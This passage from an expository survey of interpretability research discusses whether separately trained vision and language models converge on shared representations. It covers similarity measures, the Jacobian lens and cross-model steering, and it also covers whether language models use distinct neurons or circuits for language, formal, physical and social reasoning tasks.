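### Similarity without learning

Untrained networks can also get high similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.612. With random weights, the same networks had a CKA of 0.864. Their neighbour score was also higher with random weights, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 after training.

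Usama and Chang attribute this to the shared transformer design. Untrained transformers of different sizes process text in much the same way, and training then makes them less alike as each develops its own methods. They also found that trained models' representations were more alike on problems most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830), so similar representations may reflect shared errors. Mathematics problems showed the reverse pattern.

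This result is a strong reason not to treat raw similarity as shared knowledge, but it doesn't explain away the match between trained vision and language models. All the models in the experiment were language models given the same text. An untrained vision model and an untrained language model have no common input, and nothing in their random weights connects a picture of a ferry with the word "ferry".

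*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which large models can look similar by chance. CKA between unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so wider models get higher scores. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

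Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole measurement, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they know what scores chance produces. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated version of a score $s$ is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

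A raw score of 0.40 with a $\tau$ of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14, and a score below 0.30 becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

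Koepke and colleagues accept the calibration but dispute the word "local". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 still cover a broad area, so the remaining agreement is on coarse groups. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, address such disputes by arranging the criteria for similarity in a lattice, a partial ordering from weaker to stronger. They put the convergence that Huh and colleagues claim at the top and the neighbour overlap that they measured near the bottom. The overlap therefore can't establish the convergence, but it doesn't refute it either.

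Measures of this kind can't determine what a representation is about. Suppose a pattern inside a network appears for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. It might represent dogs and sometimes appear by mistake, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't resolve it. The paper recommends studying how a network uses its representations when it performs tasks.

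### The Jacobian lens

One way to study what a representation does is to change it and see how the output changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose. For each word, the lens finds the direction in a layer's activations that most raises the model's tendency to say that word, now or later in the text. It works as follows:

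1. Run a prompt through the model and choose a layer. For each number in the residual stream there, calculate how much a tiny change would alter each number in the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones. This table of rates is called a Jacobian matrix.
2. Repeat this for many positions in about a thousand prompts, and average the tables into a single matrix $J$.
3. Take the list of weights $u_t$ that the model uses at the end to turn its final residual stream into a score for word $t$.
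4. Combine the two to get the word's direction at the chosen layer, $v_t = J^\top u_t$.

Suppose a residual stream holds only two numbers, $(h_1, h_2)$, and the later layers on average turn them into $(2h_2, h_1)$. If the model's score for "elephant" is the first final number, then $u = (1, 0)$. That number is twice $h_2$, so the elephant direction at the earlier layer is $(0, 2)$. Increasing $h_2$ would therefore make the model more likely to say "elephant".

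The averaging matters because a concept can affect the output in ways specific to one prompt. If the prompt asks "Is this a dog?", activity related to dogs will raise the probability of "yes". Over a thousand varied prompts, such effects mostly cancel, but dog-related activity still tends to lead to the word "dog".

Researchers can use the lens to read a model's activations by checking which word directions match them best. They can also use it to change the activations by adding a word's direction, which is called steering. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. They replaced the soccer component with a rugby component, and the model answered "Rugby".

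Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the internal state that a few of these directions can describe at a time. They propose that it works as a shared workspace within the model. It accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. According to a theorem in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a direction chosen by this averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of that variation, so its influence on the output doesn't indicate how much of the representation it accounts for.

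### Steering a vision model with words from a text model

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tests whether the direction for a word in one model also works in another. The two models use different coordinates, so the direction can't be copied across unchanged. But if both models arrange their words in the same shape, rotating one arrangement should align it with the other.

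They looked for a rotation $R$ that brings the directions $a_t$ in model A as close as possible to the directions $b_t$ in model B:

$$\min_{R}\sum_t \lVert R\,a_t - b_t\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } R \text{ preserving lengths and angles}$$

When the models have different widths, it does this only within the part of the space that the two can share. The important step is to fit $R$ on some words and test it on others, because a rotation that had only memorised its training words would not work on the rest.

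In one test, Murphy and Brostow transferred a direction from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, to Qwen3-VL-2B, a model for answering questions about images. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words that didn't include "dog" or "elephant". They then subtracted Llama's dog direction from its elephant direction, rotated the result and added it to Qwen3-VL's activations for a photograph of a dog. When asked what was in the picture, Qwen3-VL output "elephant".

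The change also stayed in the part of the picture where they applied it. They showed Qwen3-VL two dogs side by side and steered one half of the picture. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, Qwen3-VL named the new object only in the steered half in 92% of tests. Qwen3-VL's own direction for the object worked in 100% of tests, while a rotation fitted on shuffled words never worked.

Steering works partly by forcing a word into the answer whatever the picture shows, but most of its effect depends on what is in the picture. Murphy and Brostow tested this by adding the same difference (new object minus old) to pictures that didn't contain the old object. The success rate was 38% on unrelated photographs and 26% on a plain grey image, compared with 72–87% (depending on the strength of steering) on photographs of the old object.

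Some of it also comes from which words occur together. Rotating GloVe vectors, an older kind of word representation built from co-occurrence counts, changed the answer in 51% of tests. With the Jacobian-lens directions, the answer changed in 74% of tests when Murphy and Brostow restricted the rotation to the same number of dimensions as GloVe, and in 87% without the restriction.

The method also worked on SDXL, an image generator. Given the prompt "a photo of a wardrobe" and a rotated direction from wardrobe to fish, SDXL drew a fish. Over 60 pairs of objects, it drew the new object in 55% of images with rotated directions, compared with 89% with its own directions.

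But Qwen3-VL and SDXL had both learned from images with text, and Qwen3-VL contains a language model that produces its answers, so it isn't so surprising that directions from another language model work in them. A better test of the Platonic hypothesis used 19 image classifiers that had never processed any text and had only learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on some of the class names and used it to steer the classifiers towards 120 others. On average, the target class's odds rose about twentyfold relative to the other classes, which on a logarithmic scale was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. Directions from the classifiers also made the matching words more likely in language models. All 437 pairs of models showed an effect both ways.

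This is good evidence that separately trained vision and language models have something in common that affects their output. The overlap is partial, though, and people chose the 1,000 classes, which correspond to English nouns. The classifiers were not trained on text, but their labels still reflected which distinctions English speakers find worth naming. DINOv2, which was trained without labels, is an exception. Its activations resemble those of language models, but when Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier on top, its Jacobian-lens directions matched the language models' directions no better than those of a network with random layers did.

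### When two modalities must give the same representation

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved that under certain conditions, separate networks learn the same representation up to a rotation. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is a network that learns from pairs of related inputs. Training pulls the representations of each pair together, while a second term in the objective stops the network from giving every input the same representation. The theorem requires that:

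- every modality shows the same finite set of world states, and no two states look identical in any of them;
- the training pairs link the same states, equally often, in every modality;
- each network reaches the best possible value of the training objective, with as much data as it needs;
- the best solution is unique, apart from rotations.

Under these conditions there is a single representation $h$ of the world such that

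$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m\,h(z)$$

Here $g_m(z)$ is how state $z$ appears in modality $m$, $f_m$ is the network for that modality and $Q_m$ is a rotation. Because each picture stands for exactly one state, the proof can replace every picture in the training problem with its state, and do the same with every caption. The two training problems then become identical, so they have the same solutions. The last condition is the hardest to prove. Balestriero and LeCun proved it for one family of training objectives, provided that the directions the network keeps stand out clearly from those it discards.

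When the pairs link different states in different modalities, a second theorem limits how far apart the representations can be. Balestriero and LeCun use this to explain why current models match only partly. Two photographs of one scene differ in viewpoint and lighting, so a network that learns to match them can ignore viewpoint. Two crops of one photograph also share the viewpoint, so the network may use part of its representation to encode viewpoint unnecessarily. Balestriero and LeCun show that predicting the next token resembles the second case, because the start and continuation of a document share style and word choice.

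Their experiments support this. A small text JEPA trained on different descriptions of the same image needed 21.6 million samples to match DINOv2 as closely as a next-token predictor did after 900 million. After 900 million samples, the JEPA scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which has over 600 times as many parameters. These scores are again for ten neighbours among 1,024, so they don't show that the details match. They do show that the choice of training pairs can improve broad agreement with fewer resources than increasing model size requires.

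The condition least likely to hold in practice is that each modality distinguishes every state of the world. The caption "A dog on a beach", for example, fits millions of different scenes. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that this mismatch will remain however large models become, because pictures and text contain different information and converting one to the other cannot restore what is missing, though it accepts that a partial match is likely.

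### How steering can work when neighbours differ

A vector for "elephant" from one model can work in another even when the models' nearest neighbours hardly overlap, because this transfer requires less agreement than a high neighbour score does. In the earlier example of nine dogs and nine boats, suppose that in both models, after rotation, the dogs lie within one unit of the point (0, 0) and the boats within one unit of (10, 0). Adding (10, 0) to a dog's position moves it in among the boats in either model, even if one model arranges its dogs by pose and the other by breed. The neighbour score with $k = 2$ depends only on these arrangements within each group.

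Real models seem to share a few broad directions in this way. Herbst and colleagues compressed language models' representations from thousands of dimensions to about 100 and kept most of their match with vision models. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the strongest patterns of variation, the agreement in distances peaked at three patterns (0.75) and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The weaker patterns weren't noise, because they were similar across models of the same modality.

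The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Neighbour scores depend on the whole representation, whereas the Jacobian lens selects directions by their effect on the output and can leave out most of the rest. Murphy and Brostow fitted their rotations on single words, which name categories, so a vector for "elephant" contains no information about a particular elephant's pose.

In the classifiers trained without text, steering was less accurate between closely related categories, as expected if the agreement is mainly coarse. When steering raised a target class's score, its close relatives' scores rose about two-thirds as much. The target rose more than all of these relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

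## Do different kinds of task use different neurons?

Researchers can't tell from similar representations whether two tasks use the same neurons, so they measure how much each neuron contributes to each task, or disable neurons and check which tasks the network gets worse at.

Image networks provided an early example of tasks separating without help from the designers. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across a picture, both to name objects and to recognise faces. They disabled the filters in the last convolutional layer one at a time and measured the effect on each task (Medical Xpress, 2022). They found that the networks had developed separate systems for faces and objects.

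The separation came late in the processing. The early stages did more general visual processing, according to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*. The separation also varied by category, and was weaker in networks that learned food or cars alongside other objects, according to a talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide.

A network can also develop specialised groups of neurons that several tasks share. Neuroscientists trained a small recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself at every step) on 20 tasks of the kind they give to monkeys, such as remembering a direction or comparing two stimuli. Its 256 units formed about 15 clusters, which mostly handled processes that several tasks had in common. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* describes this kind of reuse as typical of networks trained on several tasks.

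But the clusters depended on an apparently minor design choice, the fixed function that each unit applies to its input. The neuroscientists tried four functions. With two of them, more than 80% of networks formed more than five clusters, while with the other two, about 80% formed only two clusters, the fewest the method could report. So specialisation is common in small networks but not inevitable.

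### Attribution patching

Researchers can directly measure how much a neuron in a language model matters by running the model on a problem, replacing the neuron's activation with the one it has on a slightly different problem, and seeing how the answer changes. But this takes a separate run for each of the model's millions of neurons. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all the effects at once.

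Han and colleagues applied it to pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers. One pair is "86 + 15 =" (101) and "86 + 16 =" (102). If $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, its score is

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $L$ is the logit of 101 minus the logit of 102, which measures how strongly the model favours 101 over 102. Logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The gradient $\partial L/\partial z_i$ is the rate at which $L$ changes as the neuron's activation increases.

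Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the original problem and 0.5 on the alternative, and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, so giving it its activation from the alternative problem would reduce the model's preference for 101 by about 0.6. This estimate is approximate because it assumes that the preference changes linearly with the activation. If the neuron had no influence on the answer, its gradient and score would be zero. A neuron with an activation of 3.0 on both problems also has a score of zero, even if the model would do badly without it.

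Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and summed them over all the pairs in a task. They then listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Eight of the tasks tested language, such as choosing "stand" or "stands" after "The actresses". Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and short Python programs. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether a hollow rubber duck floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how Ali feels after losing a competition. Average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in every domain. Han and colleagues analysed only pairs on which the model got both answers right.

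They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of 1,000 neurons have 200 in common, the index is 200/1,800, or 11%, even though 20% of each list is shared.

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. The gap appeared in all six models, and the tasks that overlapped most were largely the same in each. Han and colleagues had a program sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. The groups matched the four domains well, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

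All four domains had most of their important neurons in the middle and late layers, but the neurons within those layers were largely different for each domain. Only language also had many important neurons in the early layers.

An overlap of 3.0% is small but far larger than chance would produce. If each list were a random 0.1% of the network, a neuron on one list would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on the other. Two lists of 1,311 neurons would then share about 1.3 neurons, an overlap of 0.05%. With an overlap of 3.0%, they share about 76, roughly 60 times as many.

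Assuming random choice from the whole network underestimates the overlap expected by chance, because the important neurons are concentrated in certain layers. If they all came from one fifth of the network, chance would produce an overlap of 0.25%. The observed overlap would still be 12 times as high, so tasks in different domains share some of their most important neurons.

Even within a domain, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share only about 23% of the neurons in each list. The four domains are therefore loose groups of tasks, and each task has many neurons of its own.

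The contrast also shrinks as the lists get longer. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with four cut-offs. The last column gives the overlap between random lists of the same length.

| Neurons listed per task | Same domain | Different domains | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

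Among the top 5% of neurons, tasks in different domains share almost as many as tasks in the same domain. Han and colleagues point out that longer lists overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only about a quarter of the 10.2% overlap. So the specialisation is real but mostly confined to the highest-scoring neurons, and tasks share many of the rest.

### Disabling the neurons

Attribution scores only estimate how much a neuron matters, so Han and colleagues tested the neurons by intervening on them. For example, the model might run on 86 + 15 while the neurons that matter most for multiplication get the activations they would have had on 86 + 16. If addition depends on the same neurons, this should push the model's answer from 101 towards 102. They ran this test for every pair of tasks.

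Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the neurons came from another task in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from a different domain. The domains varied a lot:

| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
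| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, and so about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, which means it dominates the average of 25.9. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average to about 19. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant. The evidence for a separate set of social neurons is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures, though social tasks did overlap significantly more with each other than with tasks in other domains (8.6% against 3.0%).

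The size of the losses also depends on the method. Replacing an activation with its value from the other problem actively misleads the model, which is harsher than simply removing information. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation:

| Domain | Value from the other problem | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
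| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

These are losses on other tasks in the same domain. Even the milder methods lowered scores more on these tasks than in other domains, where removing the same neurons lowered scores by at most 0.7 points. But the model could still do most of its physical and social reasoning without the neurons that matter most for a related task. These results are good evidence that the neurons are selective, but much weaker evidence that a domain depends on them.

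Disabling more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less confined to one domain. Disabling the top 5% of neurons with the misleading values lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and by 16.6 points on tasks in other domains.

### Could the wording explain it?

Physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention feelings, so the neurons might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues ran the same procedure on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that has learned the words but can't do most of the tasks. It got both answers right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. Random guessing would get 25%. GPT-2 did worse than that on those three kinds because it tended to give the same answer to both problems in a pair.

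In GPT-2, the language tasks used different neurons from the other tasks, but the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separated from each other. Neuron overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as between them, but only 1.6 times as high without the language tasks. The ratios in the larger models were between 3.5 and 5.9. Since the same prompts don't produce the full pattern in every model, vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain it. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the separation comes from being able to do the tasks or from something else about large models.

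Han and colleagues also tried grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. The best of four similarity measures, a model that compares the meanings of sentences, produced groups that matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for groups based on neurons. After the researchers controlled for this measure, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains, but the difference was about a third as large as it was with two of the other measures.

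The question format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks give the model two worked examples and then ask for one of two labels, such as "floats" or "sinks". Some of the overlap among these tasks could come from matching a new case to an example rather than from physics. Three of the social tasks also give two examples, which may be one reason physical tasks share more neurons with other domains (4.7%) than language tasks do (1.0%).

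### What a contrast leaves out

Attribution patching finds the neurons that account for the difference between two answers, which may be a small fraction of the neurons the model needs to reach either one. In "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", a neuron that responds to the 86 or the plus sign will probably have the same activation both times, so it will score zero. If the same neurons represented what was being asked in arithmetic, physics and social reasoning, they could be essential to all three and still be missing from every list.

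Brain scans have the same limitation. Neuroscientists find the language network by comparing brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read made-up words. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that people need their visual system for both, so the comparison excludes it. This helps isolate what is special about language, but the result leaves out some of what reading requires.

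Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from the other problem in the pair changes nothing if the neuron has the same activation on both, so this intervention can't test what such a neuron does. Setting the neuron to zero would affect it, but Han and colleagues only did this to neurons that already had high scores.

They also scored only feed-forward neurons, so their results don't cover attention heads, some of which models reuse across quite different tasks. Because they recorded the scores at the last token, they could miss processing that happens while the model reads the question.

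This matters most for the claim that language and reasoning are separate. Understanding either version of a physics question takes the same grammatical skill, so neurons for parsing sentences should mostly cancel out when the two versions are compared. The 1.0% overlap between language and the other domains therefore can't show that physical reasoning works without language neurons.

The interventions are better evidence for this claim. Disabling language neurons barely affected the other domains. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B what would happen to a rubber band left in a hot car. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model's answer had grammatical mistakes but the physics was still right. Doing the same to the physical reasoning neurons produced a grammatical answer with incorrect physics. A real separation would produce this pattern, though one question can't establish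 much.

The sorting program recovered the groups from the overlaps alone, but Han and colleagues assigned many tasks to brain networks by hypothesis. The match with the brain is therefore less certain than the groups themselves.

### Low overlap even between grammar tasks

Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network in five smaller models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and found much less evidence of one. They compared five tasks on grammar and word use with five that need reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

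Instead of listing the top neurons, they looked for circuits that were sufficient for each task. They treated the model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward layers, with connections from earlier components to later ones. They ranked the connections with a more accurate version of attribution patching, then kept adding them until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's normal performance while everything outside it received activations from the alternative problem. The measure of recovery was

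$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the full model's performance, $m_C$ is the performance with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is the performance when every component receives the wrong activations. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing.

The circuits were small. The largest contained about 3% of the model's connections, and the one for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% on average. The median overlap, again measured by the Jaccard index, was 15% between two grammar tasks, 11% between two reasoning or knowledge tasks, and 11% between one task of each kind. Nearly all of these overlaps were well above chance, but grammar tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the other tasks.

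Some related tasks did overlap a lot. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 43%, and three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects overlapped by 27% on average. But when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by overlap, the groups mixed grammar tasks with reasoning tasks.

The figures are low partly because the circuits differed in size. A circuit with 0.71% of the connections can't have an overlap above 24% with one that has 3%, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every task in a model a list of the same length.

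Hanna and colleagues then tested whether one task's circuit could do another task, which divided the tasks more clearly. Grammar circuits recovered a median of 11% of normal performance on other grammar tasks, and reasoning circuits recovered 14% on other reasoning tasks. Across the two groups, the medians were 1% and 5%. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all the grammar tasks together, apart from the others. Evidently, a circuit can share some components with another task's circuit without being able to do that task.

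Every circuit also included every feed-forward layer, a shared part that Hanna and colleagues call a backbone. Removing the backbone from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%, so the tasks shared more than the backbone.

These results and Han and colleagues' could both be right. The two experiments found similar overlap among language tasks, about 10% for Han and colleagues and 15% for Hanna and colleagues. The overlap between language and other domains differed more, at 1% and 11% respectively. Hanna and colleagues' main analysis treats a whole feed-forward layer as one component, so two tasks that use different neurons in the same layer can still appear to share it. This could explain the difference if the domains use different neurons in the same layers, as Han and colleagues found.

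Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with much smaller units, the individual numbers in each component's output. With these units, the overlap was low between nearly all tasks, and the grammar tasks did not form a distinct group. So the choice of units probably explains only part of the disagreement. The models also differed in size and training, and grammar circuits might become more alike in larger models.

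### Neurons that every task needs

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched instead for neurons that are very active whatever the task. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and a multilingual task. Within each part of the network, they kept only the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then disabled the strongest of these, a few more at a time, until the model stopped working.

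In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, setting 90 of about 1.2 million neurons (0.0072%) to zero reduced the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual mathematics and programming to zero. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed each score by about two percentage points at most. In Qwen3-8B, however, disabling random neurons reduced the mathematics score from 94% to 64%.

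Ji and colleagues call these "keystone neurons". Their definition of a neuron is broader than usual and includes individual channels in the attention layers as well as the feed-forward layers, so the result doesn't mean that the model depends on 90 feed-forward neurons.

A small general-purpose reasoning centre could explain these results, but so could the unusually large activations of some neurons. Hanna and colleagues, criticising earlier searches for a language network, note that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Setting one of these neurons to zero gives the rest of the model inputs unlike any it received in training, which can wreck its output whatever the neuron was for.

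Ji and colleagues tested part of this explanation by replacing each neuron's activation with its own average instead of zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores still fell to zero, so the neurons aren't just supplying a large constant. The experiment shows that every task depends on these neurons, but not what they contribute. If a computer needed a voltage that varied from moment to moment, fixing its power supply at the average voltage would stop it from doing arithmetic, even though the power supply does no arithmetic.

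Attribution patching could easily miss the keystone neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their activations were high and varied little between prompts and tokens, so the difference in activation between two nearly identical problems would often be close to zero. A model can therefore have some neurons that are necessary for every domain and others that matter mainly for one, and Han and colleagues' method is much better at finding the second kind.

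### Why would specialisation arise?

The brain may specialise to save energy. It uses about 20% of the body's energy, and activating only a few neurons for each task saves some of it. Language models aren't penalised during training for having too many active neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation. They suggest that interference is enough to produce it.

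Using separate neurons for different kinds of task avoids two kinds of interference. The first occurs while a model is processing its input. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel might take deduction to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to work out a motive, and physical reasoning to decide whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons had to represent all of this at once, the information could get mixed up. The second occurs during training. For example, training on new film reviews changed the toy network's shared adder and ruined its arithmetic.

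This explanation is plausible and fits the experiments on faces. Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects, which suggests that the two tasks need different features. But Han and colleagues examined models only after training, so they found specialisation but did not establish what caused it.

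Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) argue instead, in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, that specialised neurons form only where the training data are already divided into different kinds of token. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, so training on each mostly changes different weights. Questions about biology and physics are both in academic English, so training on them changes mostly the same weights.

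Researchers looked for neurons that were much more active in one domain than in three others, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has 25% of its activity in each. When the domains were four groups of academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in one domain. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons did.

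Armstrong and colleagues also disabled the 2% of neurons in Mistral-7B that were most specific to Chinese. This made the probability that the model typically gave to the correct Chinese token about 5,000 times lower than disabling random neurons did, but hardly affected English.

The paper describes the damage for academic subjects as flat, which is a slight exaggeration. Disabling the neurons most specific to a subject group lowered scores in that group by an average of 12 to 18 points, depending on the model, and in the other groups by 3 to 8 points. Part of the damage to other groups came from disabling the neurons for elementary science, which lowered scores in every subject. Neurons seem to specialise somewhat by subject, but far less than by language.

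A simple classifier identified a question's subject group with over 85% accuracy from the model's activations alone. So a model can represent the difference between biology and law without separate neurons for each.

If interference is responsible, neurons should divide according to the computation a task requires, even when the tasks are worded similarly. If the division of the training data is responsible, they should divide according to the tokens, even when the tasks require similar computation.

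Han and colleagues' results mostly support interference. Arithmetic written in words ("one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five") shares neurons with arithmetic written in digits, although the tokens are different. Physical and social reasoning tasks are both written in everyday English, but the neurons most important for each are largely different.

One of Armstrong and colleagues' own results is also hard to explain by tokens alone. On 150 school mathematics problems written in English, disabling the neurons most specific to code lowered the models' scores by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random neurons. In all three models, it also lowered scores more than disabling the neurons most specific to English. This suggests that code and mathematics share computations despite their different vocabulary, which agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that the two share neurons.

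Spanish and English provide the strongest evidence for the token-based explanation, because a model has to do much the same things in both languages but still develops separate neurons for them. However, many of those neurons may only handle vocabulary. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, where the model selects which word to produce, and disabling the Spanish ones lowered the score on the mathematics problems by at most 4 points. Differences in vocabulary could easily produce separate neurons for each language in the same model where interference produces separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning.

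## What do text, images and reasoning share inside one model?

Han and colleagues sorted tasks by subject and found largely different neurons for each group. But tasks on different subjects can need the same operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. Attention heads, which their method left out, do most of this copying.

### One circuit for names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early and fairly small language model. In the first, the model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". In the second, it reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of the pencil.

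They replaced the outputs of attention heads with the outputs from a different prompt, noted which heads changed the answer most, and then worked backwards to the heads that feed into those. For the names, the circuit works roughly like this:

1. Some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice.
2. Inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name.
3. Mover heads attend to the names that remain and copy "Anna" to the output.

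The colour circuit also starts by detecting a repeated word, "pencil", and ends with mover heads copying a word. But in between, the repeated word marks where to look instead of what to ignore, and a few "content gatherer" heads carry that information from the question to the last token.

Of the 32 heads that belonged to either circuit, 25 belonged to both, a Jaccard index of 78%. Hanna and colleagues found much lower overlaps, but they counted connections, and a model has far fewer attention heads than connections to choose from.

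GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as expected from the names circuit. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and it is good evidence that the parts fit together the same way in both tasks.

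Not every pair of tasks shares parts like this. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit in the smaller GPT-2 Small for deciding which numbers are greater than another has essentially no heads in common with the names circuit. The names and colours tasks, by contrast, both consist of picking a word from the prompt and copying it, so their shared heads look more like what Fodor called a horizontal faculty, which does one kind of operation on any subject.

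More recent work found that a model reuses some attention heads for both symbols and ordinary language. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave a small model, Pythia-410M, meaningless strings with different numbers of Bs and Cs, and identified the heads that made its preference between "yes" and "no" depend on the counts. They then gave it sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Removing eight heads chosen using only the strings lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The eight heads may compare evidence in both tasks, but since both tasks end in "yes" or "no", some of the heads might only help to choose between those two words.

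Han and colleagues' result for arithmetic supports the same conclusion, since sums written in words shared neurons with sums written in digits. Both are text, though, so a picture of a sum is a harder test.

### The same question about a picture and a text

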